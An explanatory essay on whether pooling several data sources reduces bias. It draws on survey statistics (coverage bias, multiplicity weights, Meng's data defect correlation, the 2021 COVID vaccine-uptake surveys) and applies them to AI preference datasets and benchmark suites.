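# Does pooling several data sources reduce bias? Evidence from survey statistics, applied to AI preference datasets and benchmark suites

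## Coverage, bias and the case for using more sources

Pooling means combining several datasets by joining their records or averaging their results. AI developers pool preference datasets. Each entry in a preference dataset has a prompt (a request someone types to an AI model), two or more model responses, and a judgement of which response is better. Developers train models on these judgements, so it matters who made them. If a developer joins ten preference datasets from ten different teams, is the result less skewed than any one of the ten?

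A natural guess is that pooling datasets reduces bias, because each team will have missed different people and one dataset will fill the gaps in another. Official statisticians, who run censuses and national surveys, have considered the same guess for decades and have sometimes been able to check it. They also have separate terms for things that people making this guess treat as the same.

### What a source can reach

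A target population is everything that a statistic should describe. For the US unemployment rate, that is civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions. A frame is the list or channel through which members of the target population can enter a dataset. The Census Bureau measures unemployment with the Current Population Survey, which samples about 60,000 eligible housing units a month from a file of addresses. The US National Academies' *Types of Data and Methods for Combining Them* (2023) explains that people who are temporarily homeless have no chance of selection because they have no address on the file. Coverage is the extent to which the frame reaches the target population. Nonresponse is a separate problem that occurs when the bureau selects a household from the frame but nobody answers.

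Coverage bias arises when the people a source cannot reach differ from those it can, and its size depends on both how many are missing and how different they are. The same holds for nonresponse. The National Academies note that a survey with a 90 per cent response rate can be badly wrong if the other tenth are very different from those who responded, and that a survey with a low response rate can still be close to the truth.

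Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, describe a researcher who wants to know what share of US adults lack health insurance and hands out the questionnaire in doctors' waiting rooms. People in waiting rooms are more likely than others to have insurance, so the survey underestimates the share who lack it. If 90 per cent of all adults have insurance but 97 per cent of waiting-room patients do (these numbers are invented), 100 questionnaires might give 95 per cent one week and 99 the next. That scatter is variance, and more questionnaires reduce it; with 10,000, the result will hardly move from 97. The seven-point gap between 97 and the true figure of 90 is bias, and surveying more patients won't remove it. Using ten waiting rooms instead of one won't remove it either if their patients are alike; the researcher needs to survey people somewhere that the uninsured go.

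The same problem occurs in AI data. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used PRISM, a set of conversations in which users graded every model response for satisfaction, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then estimated average satisfaction as if they had sampled at random. The error persisted as the samples grew, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true average far less than 95 per cent of the time. In the smaller samples, which contained 5 per cent of responses, a correlation of only 0.029 between a response's grade and its inclusion was enough to cause these errors.

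### Why statisticians want more sources

For most of a century, official statistics relied on probability samples, in which every member of the frame has a known chance of selection. In *From multiple modes for surveys to multiple data sources for estimates*, Citro (2014), who directed the US Committee on National Statistics, argued that these samples were no longer enough on their own. She cited an estimate that cooperation with surveys had fallen by three percentage points a year across 16 Western countries from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. People who did take part skipped questions, and statisticians were using estimates to fill in a third of all income in the main US income survey. Coverage was also incomplete. The address file was good, but households did not always report everyone living at the address. Before correction, the March 2013 Current Population Survey accounted for only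 61 per cent of Black men and women aged 20 to 24.

Cost and demand for detail are also reasons to use more sources. The National Academies' *Statistical Methods for Combining Multiple Data Sources* (2017) describes surveys whose costs and nonresponse were rising while users wanted more frequent figures for smaller places and groups. The American Community Survey, the largest US household survey, produced 11 billion statistics a year but could give direct annual estimates only for areas of at least 65,000 people. Finer estimates require combining several years of data, merging areas or using another source.

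Administrative records are the obvious source to combine with surveys. These are files that an agency keeps to run a programme, such as tax returns or benefit claims. They are often huge, someone has already paid to collect them, and they provide a second measure of quantities that surveys measure. Most importantly for coverage, they can include people whom surveys miss. The National Academies' *Combining Data Sources for National Statistics* (2023) gives nursing-home residents and survey nonrespondents as examples. A companion chapter, the National Academies' *Using Multiple Data Sources to Enhance Data Equity* (2023), makes the optimistic case that one source may contain people absent from another, so that the two together cover more than either alone.

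That is a smaller claim than it may look, and only part of the case for multiple sources rests on it. Citro listed eight uses of administrative records in household surveys. Two directly address coverage, by providing population totals for adjusting a survey and extra lists for drawing its sample. Another is checking survey quality. The other five add variables, correct wrong answers or fill in missing ones, replace survey questions, or make estimates for small areas more precise. An agency could gain all five of these benefits while its survey still missed the same people.

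The 2017 report also warns that electronic medical records are less likely to hold information about people who lack health insurance or have not recently seen a doctor. A researcher who adds such records to the waiting-room survey has two sources that were collected in quite different ways but under-represent the same people. A shared gap is a part of the target population that all the combined sources miss or under-represent. Large, official sources can also have coverage errors. Citro recalls that Germany's population registers overstated the population until a census in 2011, because they had failed to record the departure of many foreign-born people.

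Combining sources can also add errors. To link two files, statisticians must decide which records belong to the same person, and they succeed less often for some ages, ethnic groups and income levels. The National Academies therefore warn that combining sources may increase bias for some groups, and conclude that the quality of the result depends on both the individual sources and the method of joining them. Statisticians also need data from outside a sampling frame to find out what it misses.

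So official statisticians recommend choosing sources carefully rather than collecting many and trusting their gaps to cancel. Citro advised beginning with what users need to know and working backwards to sources that "cover a known population" and have errors that statisticians understand. She rated administrative records fairly well on coverage, because law or regulation usually settles who belongs in them. She rated internet data poorly, because a collection of Twitter posts, for example, covers only people who decided to open an account.

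### What AI developers pool

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a good example of a preference dataset. Its 3,603 raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and were all hired through a single data-labelling platform. They ranked model responses by their own opinions rather than a rulebook, first for prompts the researchers had set and then for their own questions.

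Developers use data like these to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until the responses that raters preferred tend to score higher. The developer then trains a chat model to produce responses that score well, using the reward model in place of the raters to score far more responses than they could read. The simplest way to pool at this stage is concatenation, which means training on all the records together without correcting for prompts or raters that could have entered through more than one dataset. Each record then has equal weight, so a large dataset outweighs a small one unless the developer corrects for this. A developer can also train several reward models and average their scores. The data are often already mixed before they reach this stage. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a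 book on this kind of training, several parties often curate the data from a combination of paid work and consumer use, and who supplies the judgements remains an open question.

A benchmark suite is a set of AI tests whose scores people report or average together. One much-quoted example is the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth a quarter of the total. The evaluations are mainly text-based and in English. The index pools results rather than individual records, and the weights strongly affect the overall score. Forty hard physics problems count for 10 per cent of the index and 3,000 factual questions for 15 per cent, so each physics problem carries as much weight as 50 factual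 questions. The equal category weights are a design choice and are not based on counts of what people use AI for.

### Survey errors in AI data

Labelling is much like answering a web survey, in that a person reads an item and picks from a set of options. Eckman and colleagues argue that the similarity extends to selection bias, which arises in labelling when people's willingness to do the work is correlated with their tendency to give a particular label. Their example is a keen cyclist, annoyed by cars in the bike lane, who is more willing than most to label photographs of possible bike-lane violations and also more likely to see a violation in them. They suspect that preference judgements are especially exposed to this bias because they are matters of opinion, and the people who supply them are rarely representative of a wider population. Of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT,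 an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 22 per cent were Filipino and 22 per cent Bangladeshi.

In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for opinion researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) match the standard survey errors to errors in labelling. Units missing from a survey frame correspond to missing annotators and missing instances, which are items that never came up for labelling. In preference data, an instance consists of a prompt and its responses, and either can be unrepresentative without the other. A preference dataset can therefore cover three populations badly (annotators, prompts and responses), while a benchmark suite has one, its tasks.

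| What is sampled | A possible target population | A typical frame | What tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | People who use the model, or people it affects | A vendor's pool of paid workers | People who never do such work |
| Prompts | Requests that users will make | A preset list, or the raters' own questions | Requests that occurred to neither |
| Responses | All the answers a model might give | Outputs of a few existing models | Answers those models seldom produce |
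| Tasks (benchmark suites) | Work that a model will face | Exams, code repositories, older benchmarks | Work that is hard to write down or to score |

The responses that raters compare are easy to overlook. Like the answer options on a questionnaire, they limit what a rater can choose. A developer who adds raters from five more countries may broaden the coverage of raters (the first row of the table) without broadening the coverage of responses (the third row).

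### Where the comparison is weak

A survey estimates something about a population, while labels train a model to handle new cases. Eckman and colleagues accept that the labels on any single item need not mirror the public, so long as the public's views are present across the whole dataset. According to the 2026 course, "representative" also means different things in the two fields. Survey statisticians want rare groups in their true proportion, but machine-learning engineers often oversample them because a model needs enough examples to learn from. A training set whose proportions differ from the population's is therefore not necessarily bad. This is a fair objection to applying survey standards to labels for pictures of cats and dogs. It is weaker for preferences, because people disagree about which answer is better and the balance of raters helps decide which answer the reward model scores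 higher.

A deeper difference is that surveys and machine learning attach the "true" value to different things. In the classical survey model, an observed answer is $Y_{it} = \mu_i + \epsilon_{it}$, where $\mu_i$ is the true value for person $i$ and $\epsilon_{it}$ is the error on occasion $t$. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that machine learning normally attaches the true value to the item instead, $Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \epsilon_{ijt}$, where $j$ is the item that rater $i$ labels. When the item has one true value, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle, leaving out a group of raters does no harm as long as the remaining raters can label it accurately. But when each rater has their own true value, as with offensive language, leaving out a group loses information. Chew and colleagues propose a test of which model better suits a given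 task. Preference datasets contain both kinds of item, such as arithmetic questions and requests for advice on grief, so the survey analogy fits some records much better than others.

Some raters' judgements may not express a settled view, and better coverage of raters does not fix this. Survey researchers have long known that people often form an opinion only when asked for it, and that the wording and order of questions influence the answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the same doubt about the preferences used in RLHF.

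The most serious weakness is that AI data often have no stated target population. In their comparison of source types, the National Academies say that crowdsourced data usually lack a well-defined one because people choose for themselves whether to take part. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they do not specify whether "population" means the people who use a model or the people it affects, and they leave the matter to later work. Two years later, the course still included this question for its audience. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) advises builders of preference datasets to define the target population first, then recruit by quotas and through several channels. Practice in a neighbouring field suggests that this seldom happens. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets that rate the quality of arguments and found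 only five whose makers had chosen annotators to meet a standard such as national representation, while a quarter of the datasets used students.

Benchmarks have the same problem. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) write that a benchmark's items are in effect a sample from a far larger set of possible items. Only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed drew any items at random. Researchers who apply survey methods to AI testing tend not to address this problem. Kawano and colleagues treat the evaluation set itself as the whole population, which gives them an exact target but leaves open how the set relates to work outside it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adapts the survey researchers' list of errors to AI evaluation. It finds that, on 141 safety items, differences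 among three AI judges account for 43.8 per cent of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5 per cent. This result supports using more judges, but the method cannot show whether the 141 items cover safety without outside data.

"Less skewed" has no definite meaning without a target population. Statistical correction needs one too. The method in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), for example, replicates annotators' labels until the groups match their shares of a population, which requires figures for that population as well as data on the annotators. The developer with ten preference datasets can count the raters by country and may well find the pool more varied than any single dataset. But whether the pool is less biased depends on the target population, and perhaps none of the ten teams specified one.

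## What the arithmetic of pooling says about bias

Given a target population, a little algebra shows when pooling can reduce bias. A hypothetical town has 1,000 people. Of these, 800 are easy to reach, and 50 per cent of them would answer yes to a yes-or-no question. The other 200 are hard to reach, and 80 per cent of them would answer yes. The true rate is therefore (400 + 160) / 1,000, or 56 per cent.

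### The bias of one source

A source that covers only the 800 gives 50 per cent, which is six points too low. Let $m$ be the share of the population that a source misses, $\bar{Y}_C$ the average among the people it covers and $\bar{Y}_M$ the average among those it misses. The true average is

$$\bar{Y} = (1-m)\,\bar{Y}_C + m\,\bar{Y}_M$$

A source that correctly records everyone it covers gives $\bar{Y}_C$. Subtracting the true average leaves the coverage bias:

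$$\bar{Y}_C - \bar{Y} = m\,(\bar{Y}_C - \bar{Y}_M)$$

Coverage bias is the share of people missed times the difference between those covered and those missed. In the town it is 0.2 × (50 − 80) = −6 points. Two percentages cannot differ by more than 100 points, so the coverage bias of a percentage cannot exceed the share missed. A source that misses 3 per cent of people has a coverage bias of at most 3 points.

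Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020), in *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, measured both factors for web surveys in the United States. They took the answers of 402,578 people to a 2017 national telephone survey about health, and calculated what the results would have been if only the internet users had taken part. Fifteen per cent of adults had not been online in the previous 30 days. Of the internet users, 14.8 per cent described their health as fair or poor, against 38.2 per cent of the others. A survey of internet users alone would put the rate of fair or poor health 0.15 × 23.4 = 3.5 points too low. Leaving out the same people would make the smoking rate only 0.7 points too low, and the binge-drinking rate 1.4 points too high. The error in the smoking rate changes direction among people without a high school diploma. Nearly half of them were offline, and the internet users smoked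 more than the rest, so the smoking rate for that group would be 3.7 points too high.

Coverage bias therefore depends on the target population and the specific statistic as well as the frame, as Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025) explain in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*. In their European data for 2010 to 2019, the bias fell for most variables as more people went online. They warn against counting on this, because the people who remain offline may be growing less like everyone else even as their share of the population shrinks. They cite a US study by Dutwin and Buskirk, which found that omitting less than 10 per cent of the population would still bias more than 100 of 542 variables by at least 5 per cent.

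### The bias of an average

Now suppose an analyst has $K$ sources with biases $B_1, \dots, B_K$ and averages their results using weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ that sum to one. The bias of the pooled figure is the same weighted average of the separate biases:

$$B_{\text{pool}} = w_1 B_1 + w_2 B_2 + \dots + w_K B_K$$

If none of the weights is negative, the pooled bias must lie between the lowest bias and the highest. So if every source errs in the same direction, the pool can be less biased than the worst source but never less biased than the best. Giving more weight to the better sources only moves the result closer to the best one. The pool can be less biased than the best source only if some sources err in opposite directions, and even then it may not be. If one source is 1 point too low and another is 9 points too high, their average is 4 points too high, which is a larger error than using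 the first source alone.

People who expect gaps to cancel out are therefore assuming that some of the biases have opposite signs. In the town, three sources that each cover only the 800 all have a bias of −6, so any weighted average of them also has a bias of −6. This holds even if one team used the telephone, another the post and a third a website, as long as none of them reached the 200.

Lohr (2025), in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*, writes the expected squared error of a two-source estimate as the expected squared error of each source's contribution, plus twice the product of the contributions' biases. That product is negative when the biases have opposite signs. If two equally weighted sources are each 4 points too high and there is no sampling error, each contributes a bias of 2. The squares add up to 8 and the product term adds 8, for a total of 16, which is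 the squared error of an estimate that is 4 points too high. If one source is instead 4 points too low, the product term is −8 and the total is zero.

### The part that sources have in common

Real sources seldom have exactly the same bias, but they often have part of it in common. Write the bias of source $k$ as

$$B_k = b + d_k$$

where $b$ is common to all the sources and $d_k$ is specific to one of them. The specific parts average zero over the sources that the analyst might have used, and their standard deviation, or typical spread, is $t$. If they are independent of each other and each source has equal weight, the expected squared error of the pooled average is

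$$b^2 + \frac{t^2}{K} + \text{sampling variance}$$

The second term shrinks as the number of sources, $K$, grows, and the sampling variance usually does too, but the first term doesn't contain $K$. Take $b = 4$ and $t = 3$, in percentage points, and ignore sampling variance. With one source the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is $\sqrt{16 + 9} = 5.0$. With two it is 4.5 and with ten it is 4.1, and it stays above 4 however many sources are pooled. Going from one source to ten therefore cuts the typical error by less than a fifth. If $b$ were zero, the same change would cut it by more than two-thirds, from 3.0 to 0.9.

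An analyst who has only the ten results can't tell these two cases apart. The analyst can estimate $t$, which is 3 in both cases, from the differences between the sources, but can't estimate $b$ that way because it shifts every source by the same amount. Survey statisticians compare sources to find errors, and Lohr recommends this where two sources cover the same people, because a discrepancy shows that at least one is wrong. But she adds that such comparisons will not necessarily detect biases in the same direction. The three sources in the town all give 50 per cent, and someone who did not know about the 200 would probably take this agreement as confirmation.

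Pooling also makes the wrong answer look more certain. If a source interviews 80 of the 800 at random, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is about 50 ± 11, which contains the true rate of 56. Pooling ten such samples narrows the interval to about 50 ± 3.5, which excludes the true rate.

A shared gap is only one cause of a common bias. Ten surveys that copy the same misleading question will have a common bias even if they reach everybody. Sometimes only a few sources have something in common, such as a supplier of interviewees. The source-specific parts of their biases are then not independent, and the $t^2/K$ term overstates how much pooling helps.

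### People who can enter more than once

Suppose the analyst finds a fourth source, which covers only the 200. Its estimate is 80 per cent, 24 points too high and by far the worst of the four, but it is the only source with information about the people the others miss. How much it helps depends on how the analyst combines it with the others.

| Sources | Method | Result | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
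| One that covers the 800 | None needed | 50% | −6 |
| Three that cover the 800 | Any weights | 50% | −6 |
| Three that cover the 800, one that covers the 200 | Concatenation | 52.3% | −3.7 |
| The same four | Simple average of the four rates | 57.5% | +1.5 |
| The same four | Each person counts once | 56% | 0 |

Concatenation produces 2,600 records, because each of the 800 appears three times and each of the 200 once. Of these, 1,360 (52.3 per cent) are yes answers. Concatenation underweights the 200, who are a fifth of the town but a thirteenth of the records. Averaging the four rates overweights them, giving them a quarter of the weight. The average is closer to the truth here only because three of the four sources cover the 800. With one source for each group, it would be 65 per cent.

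Adding more sources that cover the same 800 people makes concatenation worse. With ten sources that cover the 800 and one that covers the other 200, the result is 50.7 per cent, so the source covering the 200 corrects less than one point of the six-point error. A fourth source that covers all 1,000 people gives the right answer by itself, but concatenating it with the other three gives 51.8 per cent.

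Lohr (2021), in *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*, explains the general problem. When frames overlap, people in the overlap have several chances of selection, and the weights that each survey calculated for its own use take no account of the others. Adding up the weighted records from all the surveys therefore gives a biased total. The remedy is to multiply each record's weight by a second weight, the multiplicity weight. Lohr's condition is that, for each person, the multiplicity weights must sum to one over all the frames:

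$$m_i^{(1)} + m_i^{(2)} + \dots + m_i^{(Q)} = 1$$

Here $i$ is the person and $Q$ is the number of frames, and a frame that does not include the person contributes nothing. The simplest weight is one divided by the number of frames that contain the person. In the town, each record from the first three sources gets a weight of 1/3 and each record from the fourth gets 1. The 2,400 records then count as 800 people, of whom 400 say yes. Adding the 200 people from the fourth source gives 560 yes answers out of 1,000. Analysts can also divide the weight unequally, for instance by giving more to the survey with the larger effective sample. Any fixed division that sums to one removes the bias from overlap, and the choice among them affects only the variance.

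The usual survey weight, the inverse of the chance of selection, does not remove the bias that arises when sources overlap. Suppose each of the four sources interviews a random tenth of the people it covers, which makes 80 + 80 + 80 + 20 interviews. Each interview then stands for ten people, and the weighted result is again 52.3 per cent. Saegusa (2018), in *Large Sample Theory for Merged Data from Multiple Sources*, makes this point for merged data in general: inverse-probability weights correct for selection within a source, but not for the bias from repeated selection across sources.

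Removing duplicate records doesn't help much either. Three random tenths of the same 800 people will contain about 217 different people, so deleting the repeats removes only about 23 of the 240 interviews and moves the result from 52.3 to 52.5. The change is small because the 800 had three chances to enter the data and the 200 had one, and most of the extra interviews are with people who appear only once. Deleting repeats is enough only when the sources record everyone they cover, as in the table.

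Multiplicity weights need less information than record linkage. The analyst has to know which of the other frames contain each person, but does not have to find that person's record in the other files. A telephone survey can ask people whether they have a landline, a mobile or both, but people can answer even such a simple question incorrectly. Lohr describes a 1997 US survey that combined a telephone sample with home visits to households that had no telephone. Some people told the visiting interviewer that they had no telephone because they thought the interviewer wanted to borrow it. Another had one in the bedroom but thought the question was only about the living room, where they were sitting. Lohr found in earlier work that even a small amount of such misclassification can produce a large bias. Someone who pools preference datasets would need to know which of the other datasets each rater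 could have been recruited for and, separately, which could have included each prompt.

The weights also depend on the sources together covering the population, which both Lohr and Saegusa assume. This assumption matters more for whether pooling reduces bias. If the analyst in the town has only the first three sources, multiplicity weights turn 2,400 records into 800 people and give 50 per cent. No weight on those records can represent the 200 people missing from them without information about those people from elsewhere. If a complete frame is too expensive, Lohr suggests that it may be better to redefine the target population as the people the sources cover and limit the conclusions to them.

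### Size and selection

So far each person has been either covered or missed. Selection can also be a matter of degree, when everyone could take part but some are more likely to. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that holds in both cases:

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the error, which is the average of the $n$ people in the data minus the average of all $N$ people in the population. On the right, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. If everyone would give the same answer, it is zero and one record is enough. The middle factor is zero when the data include everybody and large when they leave out almost everybody. The factor $\rho$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's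 answer and whether the data include that person. If people who would say yes are less likely to be in the data, $\rho$ is negative and the average is too low. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) call $\rho$ the data quality defect, the middle factor data scarcity, and $\sigma$ inherent problem difficulty.

The identity holds however people got into the data, because it only rewrites the definition of the error. For a source that records all 800, the middle factor is $\sqrt{200/800} = 0.5$, $\sigma$ is 0.496 and $\rho$ is −0.24. Their product is −0.06, the same six-point error as before.

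In a simple random sample, the size of $\rho$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For the 232 million Americans who could vote in 2016, that is less than 0.0001. Because $\rho$ shrinks at this rate as the population grows, a random sample of 1,000 describes a country about as well as it describes a city. When people choose whether to take part, $\rho$ need not shrink as the population grows. If it stays the same, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with $\sqrt{N}$.

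Meng illustrates this by pooling all the polls from the last weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. By a very rough guess, they contained the opinions of 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million responses. Suppose that the race was tied, and that 0.95 per cent of Donald Trump's supporters responded, against 1.05 per cent of everyone else. The correlation between supporting Trump and responding is only about −0.005, which is the size Meng estimated from a large election survey that year. But the pool would put Trump at 47.5 per cent, 2.5 points too low. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 2.5 points, so on this measure the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as 400 people chosen at random. The usual formula would give the pool a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point.

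A small correlation can matter in a small population too. If $\rho$ is 0.03 and the data contain 5 per cent of the population, the error is $0.03 \times \sqrt{0.95/0.05}$, or about 0.13 standard deviations, whether the population is a town or a country.

A larger $n$ reduces the middle factor, but $\rho$ can grow in magnitude to offset this. If the pollsters had doubled their samples and the response rates had become 1.9 and 2.1 per cent, Trump would still have been at 47.5. In the town, a random sample of 80 from the 800 has a $\rho$ of about −0.036 on average. A source that records all 800 has a $\rho$ of −0.24, nearly seven times as large, but its middle factor is nearly seven times smaller, so both are six points too low. $\rho$ is therefore not a fixed measure of a source's quality, and *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, notes that an increase in $\rho$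 does not necessarily mean an increase in sampling bias.

Another objection in the reply is that the framework leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias. Meng accepts a limit of this kind, and says that the identity applies when the recorded answers can be trusted. If someone works backwards from a known error to find $\rho$, as Bradley and colleagues did for vaccine uptake, the estimate also includes the effect of false or misunderstood answers. This is a reason to interpret $\rho$ with care, but not an argument for the large pool, which would have those errors as well.

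Size does matter when a dataset includes most of the population. Meng compares a survey that samples 1 per cent of people and gets answers from 60 per cent of them with an administrative file that covers 80 per cent of the population. The file is more accurate unless its $\rho$ is at least about 26 times the survey's. If the file covered only half the population, that threshold would fall to about 13 times. Few pools of volunteers come close to this coverage.

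Meng therefore concludes that, in most pools, small sources of high quality should get much more weight than their size suggests. If a true random sample of 400 people were added to the 2.3 million poll responses, concatenation would give it less than 0.02 per cent of the weight. To minimise the expected squared error, the analyst should give the sample half the weight, because its standard error and the bias of the polls are both 2.5 points. The typical error would then fall to about 1.8 points. But choosing this weight requires knowing the bias of the polls, at least roughly.

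Without such knowledge, adding a large source to a good small one can make the estimate worse. Lohr gives a formula for when this happens. Suppose the analyst has a random sample of 1,000 people from the whole population, and a file that includes 80 per cent of the population but records their answers with a slight bias. The analyst uses the file for the people in it and the sample for everyone else. The combination is worse than the sample alone if the bias exceeds $1/\sqrt{1000 \times 0.8}$, or 0.035, standard deviations. For a rate near 50 per cent, that is only 1.8 percentage points, and the threshold falls as the random sample grows.

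### What the algebra leaves open

Each of these formulas depends on a quantity that is not in the pooled data, whether the average among the missed, the common bias $b$ or the correlation $\rho$. Meng explains that $\rho$ can't be calculated from the dataset itself because everyone in it was included, so there is no variation in inclusion to compare with the answers. Eckman and Kreuter (2013), in *Undercoverage Rates and Undercoverage Bias in Traditional Housing Unit Listing*, describe the same difficulty in practice. Most surveys have no data on the people they miss, and very often even the number of people missed is unknown.

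Eckman and Kreuter found a partial way round this. Some surveys send staff to walk or drive around an area and list every home, then draw their sample from that list. In 2009 they had a second person list 49 areas that a colleague had already listed for a national survey of family life. From the 46 areas where they could match the two lists, they estimated that the second listing missed 13.6 per cent of the homes on the first. That figure covers only homes that the first person had found. Staff told them that from the street they often couldn't tell how many flats a small building contained, and that some apparent family houses had an extra unit inside. Two people can easily overlook the same flat, which is then missing from any comparison of their lists. To use the dual-system estimator, which estimates how many people two lists have both missed, an analyst has to assume how the omissions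 in one list relate to those in the other. The analyst can't work out that relationship from algebra alone, or whether ten real sources have ten different gaps or the same one.

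## Surveys checked against outside figures

Sometimes the true figure becomes known later, as when officials count the votes after an election or health agencies count the vaccine doses that clinics give. If several surveys have already estimated the same quantity, an analyst can subtract the true figure from each estimate and compare the errors. The direction of the errors shows whether an average could have been more accurate than the best survey. The true figure serves as an outside reference, meaning a trusted figure from a separate process. The comparison is fair only if no survey used that figure to adjust its results.

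### Three surveys of vaccine uptake

In early 2021, three online surveys asked US adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also collected counts of first doses from state and local offices. Bradley and colleagues compared the surveys with the CDC's counts, which none of the surveys had used to adjust its estimates.

The largest survey was Delphi-Facebook, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook. It invited a random sample of active Facebook users every day. Only about 1 per cent took part, but that produced around 250,000 responses a week. Its weights adjusted for age, gender, state and some other attributes known to Facebook, but not for education or race. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse texted and emailed a random sample of households on the bureau's address file, excluding the roughly one-fifth with no mobile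 number or email address on record. Between 6 and 8 per cent of those invited responded, or about 75,000 people in each two-week wave, and the bureau did weight for education and race. Axios-Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses a wave, from a standing panel that the polling company Ipsos had recruited by post. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to members who had no internet at home. About half of those invited to each wave responded.

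By mid-May, Delphi-Facebook was overestimating uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. Axios-Ipsos was off by 4.2 points, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi-Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph.

An analyst who had pooled the three surveys by size would have been too high by

$$\frac{250{,}000 \times 17 + 75{,}000 \times 14 + 1{,}000 \times 4.2}{326{,}000} \approx 16.3 \text{ points}$$

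With equal weights, the error would have been (17 + 14 + 4.2) / 3, or about 11.7 points. Both results hold only if Axios-Ipsos was also too high. If it was too low, the errors would have been 16.2 and 8.9 points. In each case, the smallest survey alone would have had a smaller error.

Without the CDC's count, the analyst would have had little reason to do that. The two large surveys were within about 3 points of each other, and one came from the national statistical office. They also tended to agree about which states had the highest uptake. In late March, their state rankings correlated at 0.49 with each other, but at only 0.21 and 0.26 with the CDC's ranking. *Big data, big problems*, the published reply, quotes this comparison from an earlier version of Bradley and colleagues' paper.

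### Why the large surveys erred together

Education explains part of the error. In Household Pulse's late March wave, 67 per cent of people with postgraduate degrees had received a dose, compared with 39 per cent of people with no education beyond high school. This less educated group made up 39 per cent of US adults but only 21 per cent of Delphi-Facebook's respondents, even after weighting. Delphi-Facebook also had too many white respondents, who reported higher uptake than Black or Hispanic respondents.

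But Household Pulse had weighted its respondents to match the population on both education and race, and its estimate in late May was still more than 10 points too high. Weighting makes the less educated people who responded stand in for all less educated people. If those who responded were keener on vaccines than those who did not respond, weighting does not remove the error.

Bradley and colleagues also used the Axios-Ipsos data to test whether missing offline people or poorer weighting could explain Delphi-Facebook's larger error. When they dropped the 21 people in one March wave who had no internet access of their own, the estimate rose by only half a point. When they reweighted the same wave using only age and gender, to roughly imitate Delphi-Facebook's weights, it rose by 1 point. That left it 2 points too high, when Delphi-Facebook was 11 points too high. Neither explanation therefore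 accounts for most of the difference, and they conclude that careful recruitment mattered at least as much as weighting.

They suspect that the large surveys also had too few Republicans and too few rural residents, but they could not confirm it. Neither survey recorded party, which the Census Bureau is not allowed to ask about, and neither weighted for location within a state. The cause of the two surveys' shared error is therefore only partly known. Both relied on the small minority of people who respond to an online invitation. A shared list of people was not the cause, because one survey started from Facebook accounts and the other from home addresses.

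### The dispute over the large surveys

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped run Delphi-Facebook, accept in *Big data, big problems* that it consistently overestimated vaccine uptake. They object to the broader conclusion that its data were almost worthless. Bradley and colleagues had calculated that its national estimate in April 2021 was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Reinhart and Tibshirani reply that they designed the survey to detect changes and compare places, which required many responses in each area, and that a constant bias would do little harm to those uses.

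They tested this by asking how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states as accurately as their survey did. In late March, when the survey's ranking was poor, it would have needed nearly 4,000 people. States had similar rates then, so they would have been hard to rank even with a good sample. By early May the survey's ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's, and by summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to match the survey's accuracy. Bradley and colleagues' figures show the same improvement, with the correlation rising from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May. A sample of 10 people could not rank 50 states at all, so the reply is right that Bradley and colleagues' figure of 10 applies only to the national rate.

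Bradley and colleagues observe that both large surveys overstated the level of vaccine uptake and its rise over time. Reinhart and Tibshirani answer with a simple model in which the survey's selection never changes. Half the population is twice as likely as the other half to get a vaccine and four times as likely to respond. Their ratios imply that a survey would report 36 per cent when the true rate was 30, and 72 per cent when it was 60. The error doubles from 6 to 12 points although nobody has become more or less willing to respond, so a growing error need not mean that the data are getting worse. But the survey also reports a rise of 36 points when the true rise is 30, so constant selection does not guarantee an accurate trend.

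Their other objection is that the surveys asked different questions. Delphi-Facebook and Household Pulse asked people directly whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Someone embarrassed to be unvaccinated could truthfully tell Axios-Ipsos that they knew a vaccinated person, but might have lied to the other two. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only as a possibility, and nobody had asked the same people both questions. It matters for pooling because the Delphi-Facebook team had deliberately written its question to resemble the Census Bureau's in Household Pulse, which made the surveys easier to compare but meant that any fault in the question would affect both.

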